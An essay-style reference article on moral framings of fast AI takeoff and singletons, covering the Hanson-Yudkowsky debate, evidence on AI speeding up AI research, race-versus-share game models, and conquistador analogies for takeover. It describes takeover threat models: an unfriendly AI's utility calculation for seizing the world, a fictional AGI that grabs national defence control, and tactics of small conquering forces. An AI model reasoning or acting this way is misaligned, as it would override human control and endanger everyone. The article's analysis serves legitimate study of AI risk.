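# Moral framings of rapid AI takeoff and of a single dominant AI outcome

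## What are a fast AI takeoff and a singleton?

A fast takeoff is a hypothetical jump in artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human-level to far superhuman ability within hours to months, too quickly for other developers to catch up or for institutions to respond. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Writers on the future of AI discuss the two together because a fast takeoff could give one AI, company or state enough of a lead to control everyone else.

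They disagree about how to judge that prospect. Some describe it as a war or a conquest, some as a way out of dangerous rivalries, and some as an inheritance passing from humans to machines. Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term singleton, and from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who argued about takeoff in a long series of blog posts in late 2008.

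### Growth that feeds on itself

The usual explanation for a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. In posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky predicted that one system would become far smarter than anything else over weeks or hours. Such a system could soon produce technology that would take humans decades to develop.

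Yudkowsky explained the loop with a bond. Suppose the bond pays $10 of interest a year and its owner spends the money. The owner has received $30 after three years, and the total depends only on how much time has passed, written y = f(t). If the owner instead puts every payment into more bonds, the interest earns interest, and the gain in any year depends on how much the owner already has. This is written dy/dt = f(y), where dy/dt is the speed at which y grows. If the bond cost $100, the owner would earn $300 over thirty years by spending the interest and about $1,645 by reinvesting it.

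When human engineers improve a machine, their own brains stay the same, so they are like an investor who spends the interest. An AI that improves its own design reinvests the interest, because it can use each improvement to help make the next one. Yudkowsky's example was an AI asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI itself uses the old algorithm, it can install the new one and start its next task with a better memory.

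Compound interest alone does not produce an explosion, because the doubling time stays constant. At 10%, a sum doubles about every seven years. Yudkowsky concluded that self-improvement should instead either stall or explode, and he compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.9994 further neutrons, the reaction shrinks to about a four-hundredth of its original size after 10,000 rounds. If each leads to 1.0006, it grows about 400-fold. By analogy, AI progress should peter out if each improvement opens the way to slightly too little further improvement, and run away if it opens the way to slightly more than enough. Only an exactly tuned law of diminishing returns would keep progress moderate, which Yudkowsky thought unlikely.

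The argument depends on the returns to further improvement, which can be modeled with the equation dy/dt = y^p. Here y is ability, and p measures how strongly present ability speeds up further gains. With p = 1, ability grows like compound interest, and every doubling takes the same time. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. (No physical system does that, so some limit must eventually apply.) With p = ½, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. The bond example gives no evidence about the value of p. Yudkowsky looked for evidence in evolution. Human brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human body size, so natural selection apparently did not hit steeply diminishing returns on the way from ape to human. But natural selection does not redesign itself, as Yudkowsky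 acknowledged, so this evidence bears on the difficulty of building better minds and only indirectly on the self-improvement loop.

Hanson replied that new channels of growth had opened before, and that growth through one had sometimes opened others. The question was how closely an AI that rewrites its own architecture resembles those earlier cases. People have always used tools to improve tools. Hanson observed that the resulting bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that no more than three in history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to planning such a burst. In the 1960s his team built the first computer mouse and a working hypertext system, specifically to use better tools to make better tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation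 was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that farming, science and the computer mouse all left the human brain unchanged, whereas an AI could alter the thing that does the inventing. That difference is real, but no one in 2008 could measure whether it was large enough.

### The evidence on speed

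The closest look at the loop so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, a leading AI company. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimated doubling is uncertain, since the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning.

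A doubled pace could be a one-time increase or the start of runaway acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour the doubling implies. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI capability rises through more training compute and through better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. On the simple assumption that those two matter equally, and with experimental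 computing power held fixed, progress varies with the square root of labour, so labour must multiply by between four and nine. Good ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones are used up, which raises the figure to about ten. If such gains keep compounding, Cotra writes, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a stricter test, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. METR's result does not meet that test by itself, because Anthropic's workforce and computing power were also growing.

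METR's other report of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers models open to the public. It tracks their "time horizon", the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled human needs. In METR's original chart the horizon doubled every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. The new version adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A steady doubling time means exponential growth, whereas in an intelligence explosion the doubling time would keep getting shorter. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of the earlier data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the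 doubling time changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

These results come mostly from tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. So capability is rising very fast where a computer can check the answer, but there is much less evidence of such speed in the open-ended judgement that a full loop would also need.

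Society need not change as fast as AI capabilities improve. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects arrive. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and the danger of untested drugs. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

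This is a good reason not to predict the date of social upheaval from a chart of AI capabilities. It is a weaker reason to rule out a takeover, in which an AI, or a small group using AI, gains control over the world without the consent of everyone else. An AI or a government trying to seize power might not wait for regulators as a drug company must, but it would still need factories, energy and time.

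### One decision-maker at the top

A successful seizure would produce a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) takes the term from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. The agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

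Bostrom's examples of a singleton vary widely. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine, provided no other entity could threaten the machine or thwart its plans. It could also be a human mind that someone had copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. Two other examples have no ruler. In one, every sufficiently advanced culture would come to hold the same basic values, and those values together with the people who held them would count as the "agency". In the other, a single moral code would spread because its followers had to favour one another. Once enough people followed it and could detect and punish violations, it would be in the holdouts' interest to join.

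Bostrom points out that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its policy. It therefore need not be a single mind or a bureaucracy. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, but they also carry the danger of a single point of failure.

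A fast takeoff could lead to a singleton by giving one project a large enough lead. Bostrom thought a singleton plausible if one agency gained a "decisive lead" through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, because it could then keep others from catching up. Later writers use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world if it chooses. Speed alone does not guarantee such a lead. Yudkowsky predicted that the jump would be fast and local to one system, and Hanson mainly disputed that it would be local. Hanson argued that the gap between competitors widens when early wins make later wins easier, and narrows when information leaks or competitors share standards. He noted that farming and industry had spread with far less inequality between competitors than the origin of life, whose winning form seems to have eliminated every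 other, and he attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily. If methods leak quickly enough, even a very fast takeoff could leave several independent powers, none able to overrule the rest. A singleton could also come about without any takeoff, through treaties or the slow growth of international institutions.

An AI's power is also a separate matter from its goals. Alignment is the problem of making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value; in 2008 the common word was "friendliness". When Hanson first used that word for the question of whether one competitor would dominate the others, Yudkowsky objected that it referred to an AI's final goals and behaviour. A mind more powerful than any other could still be friendly if it did not go around killing people or telling them what to do. The definition of alignment doesn't specify whose intentions count,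 so an AI that carried out a dictator's wishes would be aligned with the dictator.

### Likely, good, permissible

The literature often conflates three questions about a singleton: whether one is likely, whether it would be good, and whether it would be permissible to create one. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, citing the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states. He also says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. On the third question, he warns that creating one by force among strong opponents could involve serious losses and risks, but this concern about consequences does not settle whether anyone would have the right to do it if the losses were small.

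Hanson once parodied the step from predicting that someone will gain total power to concluding that the right people should gain it first. He imagined some very clever people who discovered a deep mathematical theory of cities, earned trillions by building perfect ones, and spent the money on a war machine that enslaved everyone else. In the parody, the most important cause in the world is therefore to make sure that "we, the friendly freedom fighters" find the theory first. Hanson was attacking the premise, since he did not believe that any such theory existed, but the inference would fail even if one did. Even if somebody will probably gain total power, it does not follow that the world would be better with the freedom fighters in charge, and it does not follow from either claim that they may take charge without asking anyone.

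The answers can differ in other ways too. A democratic world republic might be an excellent form of government and still be wrong to impose by conquest. If a singleton arose because all cultures converged on the same values, it would have no founder whose right to create it could be questioned, but the values could still be bad. Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code is harder to classify because it spreads partly by consent and partly by making life difficult for those who refuse it.

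## Does describing a technology as a war help to bring the war about?

On 29 November 2008, during the debate about takeoff, Hanson warned in a post called *Total Tech Wars* that careless talk about powerful technologies might create the conflict people feared. Yudkowsky replied in the comments and, the next day, in a post called *Singletons Rule OK*.

The immediate subject was brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would run copies of human brains, which Hanson calls "ems", as software. Yudkowsky had imagined a state that built the first emulated researchers one day before anyone else, in a world that already had advanced nanotechnology. Within an hour the researchers might be running at a hundred thousand times human speed, and an hour later at a million times. The state could publish its methods so that others could catch up, but it would have to trust that no partner was hiding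 a trick that made its own researchers ten times faster still. Carl Shulman, a commenter on the blog, doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such a project in private hands. He added that a state with a loyal population of ems could disarm the world's dictatorships.

### How a conflict turns into a total war

Hanson began by observing that every new technology benefits some people more than others and leaves a few worse off, so anyone can describe it as a race or a war. Any conflict can look like a total war to people who believe that the other side is committed to total victory, that surrender is unacceptable, and that every gain for one side is a loss for the other. They may conclude that they must never cooperate with the enemy, must tolerate little dissent or luxury at home, and must put all their resources into growing and fighting. Such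 a war can go on for a long time without any shooting, because a side may do best by growing quietly and turning its wealth into weapons only at the end.

Hanson's central claim was that a total war "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". One group's belief can be enough because everyone else has to respond to what that group does. He accepted that anyone with good reason to think powerful rivals saw a technology as a total war might have to treat it as one too.

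Big technological changes are easy to see this way because they make it less certain who will come out ahead. Suppose one country leads another by ten points on some scale of power. A change that moves the gap by five points either way leaves the leader in front, but one that moves it by twenty, with equal odds each way, gives the weaker country an even chance of overtaking. So, as Hanson put it, the prospect of a big new technology gives hope to underdogs and fear to "overdogs".

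But this holds for every big technology, and Hanson asked why ems or AI should be more warlike than the rest. Most conflicts in modern societies take place within systems of peace and property, where winners rarely hurt others much by spending their gains. Companies that developed ems could likewise seek profits and depend on other companies, if each expected the others to do the same. Hanson had defended the importance of such dependence in *Dreams of Autarky*, a 1999 essay he excerpted on the blog shortly before this exchange. He argued there that futurists tend to imagine small groups that can manage without the rest of the economy. A small group could take over the world through its own advances only if progress in its field depended on that field alone and the group could keep producing that progress at will.

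Hanson proposed two rules for discussing such technologies. People should not treat others' talk of total war as strong evidence that they intend to wage one, and they should avoid talk that others could reasonably take as such evidence. He thought the rules necessary partly because people are biased towards seeing races. In his view, governments had wasted money on many projects supposedly needed to win some technological contest, and they overestimated both the advantage of being first and the harm of letting others lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the idea that countries must give up AI regulation to stay ahead, similarly attributes part of the appeal of the arms-race frame to a preference for clear enemies, decisive action and competitive victory.

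Hanson gave no measurements of this bias. If it is real, it justifies asking for better evidence before anyone declares a race, but a particular race could still be genuine.

### What the technology makes possible

Yudkowsky's own term for the situation was "winner take all". He wrote that he would never have called it a total tech war, because the phrase was far too combative and "might spark violence even in the near term". He shared Hanson's concern about the effects of language but disagreed with Hanson's account of what he had been describing.

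Yudkowsky defines a technology as winner-take-all if, other things being equal, one party tends to end up with the option of becoming a singleton. Whether that happens depends on how steeply progress rises and how easily others can share it. The definition is morally neutral and doesn't imply combat. A party with the option might decline it or use it peacefully. Yudkowsky believed that AI was naturally winner-take-all, and that avoiding that outcome would require a special effort that might fail.

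To show what could follow, he considered an unfriendly AI, one whose goals give no weight to human welfare, that had nanotechnology when nobody else did. He assigned 10 "utilons", an invented unit for how much an agent values an outcome, to sharing technology and trading with humans, and 1,000 to taking over the universe. Such an AI would take over. If the attempt might fail and failure were worth 0, a chance of success above 1% would still make the attempt worth more than trade. If failure were worth −1,000, the chance would have to exceed 50.5%.

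Yudkowsky assumed a decisive advantage, so the odds hardly mattered in his example. The two numbers show what an AI of this sort would do if it could take over, but they are not evidence that any AI will be able to.

Hanson replied that if an "unfriendly" AI was by definition one that saw itself in a total war, of course it would fight. This missed the point of the example, in which an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would take over because it could turn the world's matter, including the atoms in human bodies, into paperclips. It would do so even if it expected humans to be perfectly peaceful, and careful language would not change its choice. Yudkowsky's payoffs apply less easily to human developers, who may care about other people's lives and freedom. For some of them, seizing the world would be worth less than trading with it.

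Hanson also argued that if everything is at stake, "winner take all" is total war, because it makes little difference whether the winners shoot you or starve you. This fairly describes what the losers have to fear, but a terrible outcome for them does not meet Hanson's own definition of total war, which was based on what people believe about each other and do as a result. A company that bought up the world's food supply through ordinary trade could starve everyone without regarding anyone as an enemy.

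### When beliefs decide the outcome

Yudkowsky then distinguished three kinds of technological landscape. In a smooth one, nobody can take everything, even if the participants keep their discoveries to themselves. In a somewhat steep one, a participant who is ahead will pull away and dominate if nobody shares discoveries, but sharing prevents this. In a landscape with cliffs, one participant may make a discovery that offers control of the world even though everyone has shared until then, or may leave the sharing agreement and still take over. Yudkowsky argued that self-fulfilling prophecies are possible only in the somewhat steep landscape. He thought that nanotechnology probably belonged there and that AI belonged in the landscape with cliffs.

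A simple game with illustrative numbers shows why he thought so. Two developers each choose whether to share their technology or to race. If both share, each gets 5. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, the racer gets 4 and the sharer gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other developer shares. Sharing is then worth 5p on average, while racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Sharing is better only if p is above one half.

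Suppose each developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will share. Sharing has an expected payoff of 3.0 and racing 2.8, so both share and each receives 5. Then someone describes the technology as a war in a widely reported speech, and each developer's estimate drops to 40%. The expected payoff is now 2.0 for sharing and 2.2 for racing, so both race and each receives 1. The speech did not change the technology, but each developer can now see the other racing and conclude that the speech was right.

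Changing one payoff can make these beliefs irrelevant. If the lone racer gets 10, as might happen on a cliff, racing is better whatever the other side does. Both developers then race and receive 1 each, although both would have preferred 5, a situation called a prisoner's dilemma. If the lone racer still gets 4 but the exploited sharer gets 2, as might happen in a smooth landscape, sharing is always better.

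Let p be the probability that the other developer shares, G what a developer gains by sharing instead of racing when the other shares, and L what it loses by sharing when the other races. Sharing is the better choice if pG is greater than (1 − p)L. When G and L are both positive, this requires p to be above L/(G + L). Sharing is never better if G is negative and L is positive, and always better if the signs are reversed.

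| Illustrative game | Both share | Both race | Lone racer | Exploited sharer | When sharing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat steep | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | If p is above 1/2 |
| Cliff | 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | Never |
| Smooth | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | Always |
| Cliff, with a danger to both sides | 5 | −5 | 4 | −6 | If p is above 1/2 |

The game counts against the literal version of Hanson's claim. In a smooth landscape, a developer who wrongly believed in a total war might race, leaving both developers worse off, but the other would still do better by sharing and so would not join the race. Hanson's claim holds in the somewhat steep landscape, where the level of trust needed for sharing depends on the slope. If the lone racer gets 3, sharing is better when p is above one third. If the lone racer gets 4.9, p must be above about 91%, so a slight rumour could be enough to start a race.

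Yudkowsky's claim that prophecies can fulfil themselves only in the middle case is too strong, because people act on what they believe the payoffs are. Suppose a lone racer would really get 4, but both developers believe the prize is 10. Both will race, however much they trust each other, and since neither ever races alone, neither discovers the mistake. Exaggerating the technology can therefore produce a race, just as exaggerating the enemy can. Yudkowsky's statement that AI lies among the cliffs is a useful warning if true, but it could do the damage Hanson feared if false.

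### A danger to both sides

The fourth row of the table adds the danger that a race might produce an AI that nobody controls. Yudkowsky's three landscapes left this out, although he worried about it more than almost anyone. If this danger lowers each side's payoff by 6 on average whenever at least one of them races, the lone racer's payoff on the cliff falls from 10 to 4, the exploited sharer's from 0 to −6, and the payoff when both race from 1 to −5. Sharing is then again better if p is above one half. So even when a technology has cliffs, trust can decide the outcome between human developers, provided that they recognise the danger. If a second racer makes an accident more likely, so that the expected loss rises to 8 when both race, sharing is better whatever the value of p.

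*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a race between states to build superintelligence. It models the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each side prefers to hold back if the other does.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model. Two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how far apart the states are in capability, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build one. The model has four regions, which the paper calls worlds. In Safe Harmony, both states pause because the danger outweighs anything they could win. In Preemption, both race. In Subversion, the leading state pauses and the weaker one races because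 it sees a small chance to overtake. Trust is the only world where a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, so the outcome there depends on what each state expects of the other.

This supports Yudkowsky's point that beliefs about a rival's next move are decisive only under some conditions. But Roussel and colleagues also stress that states act on the danger as they perceive it, so public statements can change which of the four worlds the states think they are in. A pause becomes more attractive if leaders are convinced that an uncontrolled AI would ruin everyone, and less attractive if they are convinced that the winner will take everything. This is because, in the model, the larger the winner's advantage, the worse the feared catastrophe must be before both states will stop.

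*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view and treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.) In its model, each country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, or U = m₁ − ψm₂, where ψ > 0 measures the strength of the rivalry. If safety work slows a country down, a country that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure, so both cut safety to the minimum. This conclusion follows from the equation, but the equation already contains much of the total war framing. When ψ equals 1, every gain for one country is an equal loss for the other, which is Hanson's third condition. The equation also has no term for a catastrophe that harms both. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk,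 whereas losing control of AI lies further in the future. Whether governments weigh the two dangers that way is an empirical question.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise argue that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model, but one step in their argument is weaker than it looks. In their initial game, a lone racer gets 4 and two countries that both hold back get 3 each. They then argue that the winner of a race might not be able to dominate the loser, lower the lone racer's payoff to 3, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in the revised game, racing does just as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races (1 instead of 0), so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back still has reason to race.

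Their better argument is that a country's choice affects what its rival does. A country that races may persuade its rival that racing is necessary, or that a mutual pause is impossible, and so make its own prediction come true. A table with fixed probabilities leaves out this effect. In the first game above, a developer who was certain that its choice to race or share would lead the other to do the same would be choosing between payoffs of 1 and 5.

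The American experience suggests that talk of an AI race does not start one at once or by itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and many leading models were open for anyone to download. More than a year later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the story of a race has taken hold in the United States, but that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If belief by one substantial group were always enough to start a race, both countries should already be racing. The effect could still be delayed, however, and a rival might be racing in secret.

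### A plan to take over the world

Late in the exchange, Hanson apologised if his language had offended, but restated the charge. He wrote that telling the world you are building an AI and plan for it to take over the world "sounds to me like a declaration of total war". It sounded that way to him even if the builders gathered as large a coalition as possible, designed the AI not to favour themselves, and felt forced to act because other projects would take over if they did not.

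Yudkowsky answered that anyone fighting a total war should at some point "stab someone in the throat", and that his project had stabbed nobody. He then went through Hanson's definition. He found surrender to the world unacceptable, but he did not believe the world was committed to total victory over him. He also did not think all his dealings with other people were zero-sum, since he cooperated with them whenever he shopped at a supermarket. He welcomed internal dissent and luxury, and he was not devoting all his resources to growth and fighting. He concluded that Hanson's description of his project was false if the words kept the meaning Hanson had given them.

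This is right as a description of Yudkowsky's own attitude. But Hanson had also claimed that a total war can begin when any substantial group believes in it, and the audience might be that group. People who heard that a project intended its AI to take over would have to guess what the AI would do with them afterwards, and knowing how its designer behaves in a supermarket would not reassure them much. Yudkowsky hoped to defuse such fears with Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a proposal under which an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. He expected competent and altruistic projects to cooperate more easily on this than if one built an AI for libertarianism and another built one for social democracy. In the game, such a design raises the losers' payoff. If the exploited sharer expects 2 instead of 0, there is no longer a reason to race. However,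 the losers would need to believe that the design would work and that the builders would keep to it.

Hanson said that he did not much care which English words fitted best. If a human stepped on an ant without trying very hard, he said, an aware ant might call it total war. His main point was that a human who showed an intention to squash the ant could get badly hurt if he had greatly underestimated its ability to respond. Similarly, if AIs could not easily take over, projects that announced plans for a takeover could cause a serious conflict that they had no prospect of winning.

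The example doesn't depend on what "war" means or how likely a fast takeoff is. If the AI can easily take over, the announcement gives other people a warning they may be unable to use. Otherwise, it gives them a reason to attack a project that was never going to succeed. The fears don't have to be accurate, either. Rendall and colleagues make the same point about nuclear powers, which might become quick to launch in a crisis because they feared that a rival's AI would make a first strike possible, even if the fear was unjustified. This is another way beliefs can start a war over a technology with cliffs. Even if the technology gives one party the option of taking over, others decide whether to strike first based on what they think that party intends.

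Hanson's argument gives a project that plans to take over the world a reason to change the plan or make it subject to other people's agreement, not merely to describe it more gently. It does not justify secrecy, because a hidden plan is no more peaceful than an announced one, and anyone who uncovered it would have even more cause for alarm. Hanson said that he was not suggesting a ban on speaking about anything.

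### The line of retreat

Yudkowsky suspected that Hanson found winner-take-all scenarios too horrible to judge fairly. So he asked whether Hanson had a "line of retreat", meaning an idea of what he would do if the scenario turned out to be true. A person who has planned for an unwelcome possibility has less reason to deny the evidence for it. For example, someone who dreads losing a job can judge the risk more calmly after working out how long their savings would last.

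Hanson's first answer was short. If he knew that he was in a total war, he would fight to make himself win, or failing that, those who most shared his values. Yudkowsky did not accept this as a line of retreat. He had asked what Hanson would do if AI could make large, sudden jumps in ability in one place, and Hanson had answered a different question, about what to do in a total war. Someone who came to believe in such jumps, Yudkowsky suggested, would first ask how to avoid a total war in that situation. One might, for instance, support regulations that slowed AI down in favour of enhancing human abilities. Yudkowsky also described his own line of retreat in case he was wrong about takeoff. If minds could not improve themselves fast enough to take over, he would want emulated humans to set up a constitutional order under majority control. (He thought that a future with many uncontrolled powers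 would be terrible, for reasons that belong to the comparison between a singleton and a world of rivals.)

Yudkowsky had the better argument on this point. Even if "one party could take over", it does not follow that "we must fight everyone who is not on our side", because treaties, inspection and delay are also possible responses. Yudkowsky had mentioned binding agreements himself.

Hanson's considered position was closer to Yudkowsky's than his first answer suggested. In the same comment as the remark about a declaration of war, he said that he might well join Yudkowsky's coalition, given Yudkowsky's assumptions. In a further post, *Stuck In Throat*, he summarised Yudkowsky's case and accepted its final step, that if nobody can prevent all other attempts to build AI, the only reasonable strategy is to try to be first with a friendly one. He could not accept the earlier part of the case,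 above all the speed. He doubted that an AI would double its abilities in about an hour, far faster than rival teams could respond. Another commenter, James Miller, thought the two might be talking about different periods, Hanson about the time after the first ems and Yudkowsky about the time after an intelligence explosion, or from about a day before it.

So the two men's moral disagreement depended largely on a factual one. But the step that Hanson accepted is conditional. If it is possible to stop everyone from building a dangerous AI, the argument for being first loses its force.

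Yudkowsky later put his hopes in prevention. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), he calls for an international ban on further increases in AI capability, with the specialised chips for large AI systems kept in a limited number of supervised data centres. If diplomacy failed, states would enforce the ban by destroying illegal data centres with conventional weapons. He distinguishes this force, which people can predict and avoid by obeying a known rule, from individual violence, which he rejects. He argues that attacks on particular companies or researchers would frighten the public without saving anyone, because other companies would buy the chips and other researchers would make the discoveries. On this view, someone can believe that everything is at stake and still reject some ways of fighting.

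The same essay qualifies Hanson's advice about language. Yudkowsky defends his blunt statements about airstrikes by arguing that wars often start when one side fails to predict how the other will respond. His examples are Hitler, who according to one historical view read Britain's diplomatic warnings over Poland as conciliatory, and Saddam Hussein, who is thought to have made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait. Hanson's warning and Yudkowsky's can both be right because they concern different kinds of statement. A rival has nothing to gain by holding back if it is told "We will take over", but it does if it is told "We will destroy an illegal data centre, and we will leave you alone if you do not build one", provided it believes both halves. In the cliff game, a penalty that cut the lone racer's payoff from 10 to below 5 would again make sharing worthwhile for anyone confident enough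 that the other side would share. A threat can also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, particularly if the other side thinks the rule is an excuse to keep it weak.

### A recent military example

*Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article published by Marine Corps University Press in the United States, is a test case for Hanson's definition. Zweibelson urges military leaders and policymakers to stop seeing competition over AGI as an extension of earlier arms races and to treat it as "an existential contest for the future of human civilization".

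The article comes close to Hanson's first two conditions. Zweibelson considers it plausible that an authoritarian regime would use AGI to obliterate all opposition, and doubts that such regimes would let anyone remain outside their control. He sees no way to regain military parity with a rival that has won the race, or to defend against it effectively, so losing looks much like surrender. The evidence on the third condition is mixed. Zweibelson applies a film comedian's motto, "If you ain't first, you're last", to the race, but also allows that China might spread prosperity around the world if it won. Near the end he writes that the notions of winning and losing seem misplaced, because AGI might transform humanity and remove many of the old reasons for conflict.

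His recommendations fall well short of total war. He wants strong sanctions, trade restrictions, secrecy and a government-wide effort to stay ahead, but he does not call for suppressing dissent or devoting the whole economy to the contest. He discusses international enforcement and a possible equivalent of nuclear non-proliferation, though he doubts that authoritarian states would accept real limits. He also warns, much as Hanson does, that fear of a Chinese victory could push Western countries into reckless behaviour.

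The short story that opens the article illustrates the danger even better. In 2030, an American AGI insists that it must control the country's defences to prevent an attack by a Chinese AGI. Its takeover provokes the attack it was meant to prevent, because the Chinese system concludes within twelve hours that it faces an almost certain threat. The two destroy each other, along with nearly all advanced technology.

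Elsewhere, Zweibelson makes the conflict seem more inevitable than his sources require. In the main text he uses "singleton" to mean a centralised AGI that takes control of a society and then of civilisation, although a note gives something closer to Bostrom's broader definition. From the narrower meaning he derives a "singleton paradox", in which an AGI in Berkeley that detected an emerging rival in Beijing would move to eliminate it at all costs. The paradox leaves out Bostrom's peaceful examples of a singleton, such as a democratic world republic or a shared moral code. Whether one AGI would try to eliminate the other depends on the goals of both and on whether they could reach an agreement, neither of which follows from the word "singleton".

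Zweibelson also writes that AGI may be the only emerging threat that could justify a nuclear first strike "for some societies and groups". In context, he is warning about how others might reason, not recommending a strike. A planner in Beijing or Moscow might still take it as a sign of how American officers think. Under Hanson's first rule, the planner should remember that one scholar's article is weak evidence of a government's intentions. Under Hanson's second rule, Zweibelson should have made it clearer that he was giving a warning and not proposing a plan.

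The recommended secrecy could also provoke an attack. Zweibelson thinks a lead of three to six months might be too short for safety, whereas one or two years might give democracies time to proceed carefully. But *The Manhattan Trap* points out that a rival able to spy on a project may keep pace by stealing the results, while a rival that can't may attack before the work is complete. If it can see only sanctions and closed laboratories, it has to guess what is happening inside, and articles about an existential contest are part of the evidence available to it.

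## Is an AI takeover like a military conquest?

A new AI would begin in a laboratory with no army and little money. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) that it might still defeat the rest of the world without overwhelming technology. He pointed out that small forces had defeated far larger societies with real but modest advantages. His examples were Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean, all in the early sixteenth century.

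### Three small forces

Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. Its capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled the city through him. A larger Spanish force came to arrest Cortés because his expedition was illegal, but he defeated it and added the survivors to his own army. The people of Tenochtitlan then rebelled and drove him out with heavy losses. He came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and won.

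Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He said he came in peace, ambushed the emperor at their meeting, took him hostage, and used him to give orders to his subjects. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers and more support from home than the other two. He set out to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean rather than whole empires, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

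Kokotajlo drew four lessons. A small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world, even if it starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources. Its technology and cunning need to be only somewhat better than its opponents'. It can start out knowing very little about the place it is invading, as Cortés did. Its members can also fight one another during the conquest, as Pizarro's did.

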